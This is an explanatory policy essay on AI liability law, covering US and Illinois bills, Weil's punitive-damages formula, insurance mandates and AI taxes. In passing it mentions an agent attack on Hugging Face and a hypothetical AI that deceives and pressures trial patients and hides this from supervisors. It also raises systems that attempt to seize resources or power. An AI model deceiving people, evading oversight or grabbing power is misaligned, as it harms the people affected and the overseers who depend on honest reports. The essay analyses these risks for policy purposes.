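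Britain may adopt part of the same approach. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's strict liability regime. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year. The government will then decide whether to legislate.

### Bills that would make developers pay more

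Members of Congress from both parties have proposed ways to close the gaps in American law.

| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranties | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 |
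| AI Agent Accountability Act | No reasonable safeguards against hacking by an agent it should have known could hack | Senate bill announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by its AI, even if it took reasonable care | House discussion draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary emphasises that the bill prescribes no steps for developers and relies on liability to make them careful. Plaintiffs alleging a design defect would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". According to the text on congress.wiki, a court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred.

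Businesses that deploy AI would be liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Most of the cost would then fall on the developer, which can change the model, but plaintiffs could still sue the deployer if the developer had failed. The wholesaler might still have trouble suing, because the summary says that individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue but doesn't mention companies.

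The Trump America AI Act is Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of nearly 300 pages. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that it covers financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as injury and property damage, so the wholesaler's lost orders could count. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each would be responsible for all of it. The draft would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post.

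Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, the day after a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Hawley argued at the hearing that AI companies should have to pay for faulty products like any other manufacturer. His new bill is closer to negligence. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The wholesaler would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The haulier could also be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused the damage, and courts would have to decide what recklessness means for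 software.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act comes closest to putting a price on harm. Her draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue. The wholesaler could concentrate on showing what the agent did, without having to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer would also have a reason to look for safer methods beyond those a court would require. But it would bear the risk Ramakrishnan describes, of paying for a model's harms without collecting most of its benefits.

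### A shield in exchange for a safety plan

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have reduced AI developers' liability for the largest accidents. OpenAI backed it (PPC Land, 2026), and Anthropic opposed it. The bill concerned "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

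A developer could limit its liability for critical harms by meeting three requirements. Before releasing a model, it had to publish a safety plan describing its tests, danger thresholds, security and precautions, and it had to follow that plan up to the release. At release, it had to publish a summary of the test results and what it had done about them. It would then be liable for a critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

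The bill set no minimum quality for the tests or the precautions, and no official had to approve the plan. The narrow version of the compliance defence protects choices that a competent regulator has examined, but under this bill the developer would have written its own standard. The plan also had to explain how the developer would watch for harm after release, but on a plain reading, a developer that ignored that part would have kept its protection, because the duty to follow the plan ended at release.

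A developer with a similar plan could have qualified more easily by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. A developer would not have had to publish anything further for a new model if it reasonably foresaw no important difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

Damages usually rise with the harm done, but under the shield a developer could have owed less for causing more deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a developer that was careless but not reckless could have owed $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. The shield would not have affected the wholesaler's claim, because its losses were far too small to qualify. The bill would also have rewarded weak testing, since a company that found a serious danger through thorough tests and released the model anyway might be reckless,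 while one that missed the danger because its tests were weak would probably be only careless, and so protected.

One argument for limiting liability is that a developer that fears bankruptcy may withhold a model whose benefits go mostly to others. A cap on damages could address that fear while still leaving the developer liable for a large sum. SB 3444 instead eliminated the developer's liability in exchange for documents that cost little to produce.

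The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. SB 315 creates no right for private citizens to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That provision does not affect ordinary negligence claims, which SB 3444 would have blocked.

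Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower liability shield in Congress. PYMNTS reports that it would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use their products. In return, developers would have to publish a model's key design specifications so that these professionals could judge its limits. Trading protection for disclosure makes more sense here than the exchange in Illinois does, because a doctor who understands a tool's weaknesses can prevent some of the harm. Third parties benefit from the disclosure only if the professional acts on it.

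### Federal override of state law

Congress could also reduce liability without mentioning lawsuits. Most American tort law is state law, so a federal statute that overrides state rules on AI may bar tort claims as well as state regulations.

How much state law a federal bill would override depends on its wording. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, none of which the wholesaler needs. Blackburn's draft expressly preserves "a body of common law", which includes negligence. By contrast, a moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have covered state rules on liability as well as design. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

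Trahan and Jay Obernolte's earlier draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years but, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, not laws on using them. If courts read "laws" to include negligence law, the wholesaler could lose its claim that the developer had trained an unsafe agent but keep its claim that the haulier had used one carelessly. The haulier would then bear the cost, although it has less power than the developer to fix the model.

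Courts have read such clauses broadly. Federal law forbids states to set their own "requirements" for certain medical devices, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this also barred many injury suits over devices that federal officials had approved. Even a clause that preserves lawsuits may not protect all of them. The federal car safety statute preserved common-law liability, but in 2000 the Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among different restraints. An AI developer could make the same argument if federal rules gave it a choice of safeguards and a plaintiff said it had chosen the wrong one.

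## Whether liability can price catastrophic AI risk

A claim against an AI developer is worth no more than the developer can pay, however clearly Congress or the courts define it. The worst accidents people fear from frontier AI could cost trillions of dollars or leave nobody alive to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants damages to reflect uninsurable risks, has a detailed plan for making developers pay for that danger anyway.

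### Weil's argument

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the externality that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of a more capable model, while strangers bear most of the danger. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with an even chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company values that gamble at about $50 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The company therefore wants to take the gamble even though it is bad for society, unless the public would gain at least $30 billion that the company can't collect.

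Weil thinks that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, but that most of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. He would therefore make them pay for the harm their systems cause and let them decide how to prevent it.

Weil prefers strict liability because courts in negligence cases examine too few of a developer's decisions. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he compares a developer to the driver of a heavy SUV who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

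Strict liability still fails when the damages would bankrupt the developer, because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, any further harm makes no difference to the company's finances. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe that didn't happen.

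His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

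Accidents differ in how much they reveal about the larger danger, and Weil's full formula allows for this. Each victim's punitive damages are

N × (victim's loss ÷ total expected compensable loss) × (E ÷ average E).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for, and compensable losses are those it could pay for. E measures how much precautions against a kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions halve the accidents, E is 1 when they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 when they cut it by only a tenth.

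Suppose the system is certain to deceive some patients and to miscalculate other patients' doses, and each failure does $10 million of harm. If E is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the miscalculation, the average is 0.6. The deceived patients then share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the others share about $330 million. The developer has five times as much reason to prevent the deception, although the two failures do equal harm.

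### When the award exceeds the developer's assets

In the simple version of the example, the developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong. If the chance is one in 20, it expects to pay $100 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. The full formula corrects for this by dividing by the *expected* compensable loss, which is $500,000 rather than $10 million, so the total award rises to $40 billion. Economists recommend the same correction when victims often fail to sue.

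Few companies could pay $40 billion. Suppose the developer's assets and insurance total $20 billion and the possible catastrophe would again cost $1 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a smaller accident first | Expected catastrophic harm | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Certain | $2 billion | $2 billion | **$2 billion** |
| 0.2% | 1 in 20 | $2 billion | $40 billion | **$1 billion** |
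| 5% | Certain | $50 billion | $50 billion | **$20 billion** |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | $50 billion | $1 trillion | **$1 billion** |

If smaller accidents are rare, the developer expects to pay the same $1 billion whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent or 5 per cent. The price is right only while

expected catastrophic harm ≤ chance of a smaller accident × what the developer can pay.

For a $1 trillion catastrophe, this developer therefore faces the full price of the risk up to a probability of 2 per cent if a smaller accident is certain, but only up to 0.1 per cent if the smaller accident has a one in 20 chance of happening. For human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, the price stops rising once the risk reaches one in four million, even if a smaller accident is certain.

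Weil's plan would still improve greatly on ordinary damages. Without the punitive award, a developer with $20 billion and a 0.2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe would expect to lose only $40 million from it. The plan raises that expected loss to $1 billion or $2 billion. But it only postpones the judgment-proof problem, so Weil also wants developers to carry insurance.

### Regulation first or liability first

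Weil was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung say they would choose administrative regulation if they had to choose one instrument. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until regulators act and as a useful supplement afterwards. Courts can judge each case on its facts, they are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, and the threat of damages gives developers another reason to obey safety rules.

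They doubt that lawsuits can be the main way to control AI risk. Someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or undesirable. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. How much liability deters a company also depends on the company's own view of the danger. This creates a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its risks. A rule that applies to every developer avoids this problem.

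Weil proposes legislation to address the delay. If a statute announces strict liability and punitive damages in advance, developers can respond to the expected damages before any court has ruled. He proposes compulsory insurance to address the winner's curse, because a reckless developer would then have to persuade a more cautious company to cover it. He also addresses the worry that strict liability would discourage models with large public benefits, arguing that governments can reward those benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes.

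He also argues that regulators need the same estimates of risk as juries, and need them before any accident has provided evidence. This is only partly true, because some rules are worth having across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a security rule costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth its cost if the chance without the rule is above 0.02 per cent. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and one who puts it at 10 per cent can agree on the rule, but under Weil's plan the first would recommend a $1 billion award and the second $100 billion.

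Weil is right about more expensive precautions. If a year's delay costs $10 billion and halves the risk, the delay is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. The two experts would then disagree about the rule as much as about the damages. Liability could still leave the decision to the developer, which would be an advantage if the developer's estimate were better than the regulator's.

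### Whether small accidents come first

Weil's plan depends on developers expecting a smaller accident before a catastrophe. He told the podcast AXRP that there need not be many such accidents, and in principle there need be none if the expectation alone makes developers careful. He describes two ways a dangerous system might reveal itself. It might have only a narrow, short-term goal, such as finishing a clinical trial, so that being caught afterwards would not deter it. Or it might try to seize resources and fail, harming some people before its developer shut it down.

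The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cause accidents from which people can learn, but it is weak evidence about other routes to catastrophe. If a model helps one group make a pandemic virus, the first successful attempt could be the disaster. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that developers would have too little reason to guard against dangers that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first.

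Developers might prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. Suppose a developer's system has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe and is certain to cause a smaller accident first. For $5 million, the developer could train the system not to deceive people in routine work, without changing how it would behave if it had a chance to seize power. For $500 million, it could remove the underlying danger, for an expected net gain to society of $1.5 billion. But the $5 million fix would also prevent the patient's injury that leads to the lawsuit and the $2 billion award, so the developer chooses it.

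The formula prevents a milder version of this problem. If the developer halved the number of small accidents, the remaining victims would share the same $2 billion, so it would save nothing on punitive damages. It would save only by eliminating the accidents or making them so rare that its assets could not cover the award. Weil worries about this failure but sees no strong reason to think it likely. If it happened, the law would be worse than useless, because it would have paid a developer to remove a warning that everyone else depended on.

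### Juries and judges

Even with an accident to study, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Expert witnesses would disagree, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Weil says juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little if awards are right on average.

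Random errors in awards do little harm if the developer can pay every award, but a developer with limited assets cannot pay the largest ones in full. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but juries award nothing half the time and $40 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion in assets pays only $10 billion on average, half of what it would pay if every award were correct.

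The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula that leaves juries less discretion. Jurors would count how many danger signs from a set list an accident displayed, and punitive damages would rise rapidly with the count. Weil objects that features such as self-improvement come in degrees and don't all deserve equal weight. His own formula measures the right thing, but most of its terms are much harder to estimate than a count. Legislators could enact a simpler approximation if researchers found a good one, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to work on the estimates.

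The jury would judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system. As under negligence, this could discourage a developer from running safety tests that might become evidence against it. Holding developers to what they should have known reduces this problem, but someone has to prove what better tests would have found.

American courts would also have to change their rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has held that due process limits how far these damages can exceed the victim's loss. In the example in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Economists have argued for decades that punitive damages should depend on how often wrongdoers escape payment, but courts have not adopted the idea. Weil thinks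 judges have the power to make the change but doubts that they will, so he puts more hope in legislation. He also discusses sending part of the damages to an AI safety fund, which would keep the deterrent while reducing the victims' windfall.

### Developers in a hurry

A developer that is racing its competitors may care much less about a lawsuit than about the next six months. Suppose it expects to pay $2 billion in five years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth $1.24 billion today. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that it will still exist and can be made to pay, the figure falls to $620 million. A six-month delay that halved the danger would then save the developer about $310 million, but it would save society $1 billion. If the delay cost the developer $500 million in lost business, it would go ahead at once.

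AI policy writer Dean Ball makes a related criticism in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent very unlikely disasters, because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. Weil's plan partly meets this objection by attaching the payment to a more likely accident, but it doesn't help if managers ignore that accident too.

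For ordinary risks, Ball suggests that AI systems acting for developers and their business customers could negotiate contracts that divide responsibility for each use. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. Developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits. Ball would have the contracts provide compensation for outsiders, but outsiders would have no say in the negotiations, and the two parties would save money by promising them little. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the compensation for outsiders.

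Ball doesn't expect such contracts to handle catastrophes. For those, he suggests technical standards or, once people understand the risks better, a shared insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

Weil's own list of limits includes several that no damages formula could fix.

- Safety research benefits every developer, so each has too little reason to pay for it. Weil would add prizes and public subsidies.
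- Some harms have no identifiable victim or a very indirect cause. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the market leader then cuts corners and causes an accident, nobody could realistically sue the first company.
- Developers might move to countries with weaker liability. A treaty could make each country enforce the other's judgments, but Weil doubts that America and China would agree to one.
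- Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would do little if a government took over the leading laboratories.
- A company may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, however much it would have to pay. Weil accepts that security rules and government help may be needed here.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

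Insurance could solve the problem of late payment, because a developer has to pay the premium before it releases the system. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might cause and require that amount of cover. The developer could then release the system if it found affordable cover or investors willing to put up the capital.

Whether liability can price catastrophic AI risk depends on how much cover for large losses is available. Weil said on the AXRP podcast in 2024 that the largest policies were for about $10 billion. If a regulator required $100 billion of cover and neither insurers nor investors would provide it, the requirement would amount to a ban. That might be the right result for a system whose risk nobody will take on, but insurers could also refuse simply because they had no data. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought insurers might find these risks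 prohibitively difficult to cover because the harm is unprecedented and deeply uncertain.

According to Trout, who works in AI underwriting, insurance reduces risk only under two conditions. Firms must already be too careless for some reason, such as limited assets, overconfident founders or a race for customers. The insurer must also prevent more losses than its coverage causes by making firms less careful. Trout finds many causes of carelessness in frontier AI. One is that a serious accident would harm the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the damage.

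Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that concern him, and he doesn't expect the market to fill the gap without government action. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only. The mandate is designed to create one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. A developer could not meet the mandate through an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be paying for its own accidents.

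A single insurer could inspect every major developer and would not have to underprice risks to win customers. A mutual insurer would also give developers a reason to watch each other. But it would have to charge each member for its own risk to avoid the weak incentives of the German accident associations, and nobody can yet estimate that risk well.

Trout would pair this insurance with liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer's liability would be strict, exclusive (nobody else in the supply chain would be liable) and capped. Victims would know whom to sue, and the cap would let insurers know their maximum loss.

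The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that Congress tied the cap to the most insurance the industry could buy. This helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. Operators also remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay for harm caused by criminals who stole a poorly protected model.

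Weil rejects the cap. If liability stopped at $10 billion, a developer with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would expect to pay $20 million instead of $2 billion. He argues that such a cap was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody could write rules that would make every future AI system safe. The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because a developer that can pay only $10 billion is already capped at that amount in practice. A legal cap does the most damage when a company could have paid more, and several leading developers belong to very rich companies.

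### Passing the cost to customers

Many proposals would move liability from the businesses that use AI to the developers that can change the models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that this may not make the models safer. In his economic model, several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot, pay one developer to use its system. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can also pay for more safety training of their own.

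Suppose each business that uses an AI system expects accidents to cost $30 and initially bears the full cost. If a court makes the developer pay $10 of that, the developer raises its fee by $10, and everyone makes the same profit as before. Safety spending doesn't change either, because the fee already reflected how safe the system was. The result matches Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer.

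Adding *new* liability can change safety in either direction. In the model, safety spending rises and falls with

(1 − a − w) × b.

In the product b(1 − a − w), 1 is the most any customer would pay, a is the cost per sale that remains even with a perfectly trained system, w is the cost of running the system, and b is the accident cost that safety training can reduce. If a and w add up to 0.5 and b is 0.02, the product is 0.010. If new liability adds 0.01 to b and 0.05 to a, the product rises to 0.0135, and safety spending rises with it. If it adds only 0.001 to b and 0.05 to a, the product falls to about 0.0095. The developer and its customers then face higher costs that they can do little to reduce, so the developer sells less and spends less on safety.

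The result about moving liability holds only if businesses understand the risks and can pay their share. If a haulage company would go bankrupt after an accident, making the developer liable increases what the victim receives rather than just changing who pays. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. For everyday accidents, it suggests that lawmakers should worry less about how developers and their customers divide the damages than about whether the victim gets paid.

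### Taxing AI instead

A tax does not require a victim, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant, because the state can collect it before anything goes wrong. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews recent American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to hand over stock to a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use.

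These measures would spread the gains from AI or pay for its use of resources, but they wouldn't charge a developer more for a more dangerous model. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes on unusually high profits share this limitation because a company's profit doesn't show how much harm it risks. A tax on computing power would track the danger more closely, but developers could reorganise their work to stay below a threshold. Tax cuts for models that pass safety tests would reward care, at least until developers learned to pass the tests without making the models safer.

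Weil supported a carbon tax before he worked on AI, but he doesn't want a similar tax on AI. Some AI systems can be much more dangerous than others of the same size, and a victim may be able to show which one caused the harm. Like the flat tax on the two railway lines, an equal tax on a careful developer and a careless one would give neither a reason to improve.

The stronger argument for an AI tax may be the revenue it would raise. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. A modest tax could multiply that budget, and legislators wouldn't need to estimate the chance of catastrophe to set it. Congress can also pass tax bills through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the money would go to oversight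 only if the law reserved it for oversight.

### The four tests

Shavell's four tests for choosing between rules and liability give different answers for everyday AI accidents and for catastrophes.

| Test | Frequent, smaller harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours liability | Divided |
| Ability to pay | Favours liability for large developers | Favours rules |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Depends on the size of each loss | Favours rules |
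| Administrative cost | Divided | Favours rules |

**Knowledge.** Developers can see how their systems cause everyday harms across millions of uses and can test a fix within days, while officials would struggle to write a rule for each use. A developer also knows its own model best when the risk is a catastrophe, but it has no record of past disasters to learn from. Officials may know more about biological weapons or foreign spies, and they can combine warnings from competing companies that would not share them with each other.

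**Ability to pay.** A large developer can easily pay for a crashed computer system or spoiled food. Small businesses that use AI often can't, which is a reason to let victims sue the developer too. No company can pay for a $1 trillion disaster. Punitive damages for smaller accidents can make up for the shortfall only within the limits worked out above.

The effect of liability depends partly on the chance of a lawsuit. A business that loses $800,000 has good reason to find out which AI agent caused the damage. Class actions or fines work better when 10,000 businesses lose $500 each. People at risk of a catastrophe can't sue beforehand because they have not yet been injured, and there may be no working court afterward.

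Frequent accidents could lead to thousands of expensive lawsuits, each with its own technical experts. Fixed payments, like those in workers' compensation, could reduce the expense if the injuries were similar enough for a schedule. Inspecting every use of AI would also be expensive. Catastrophic risk is cheaper to supervise because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If close supervision cost $10 million a year for each of ten developers, the total of $100 million would be worth paying if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.
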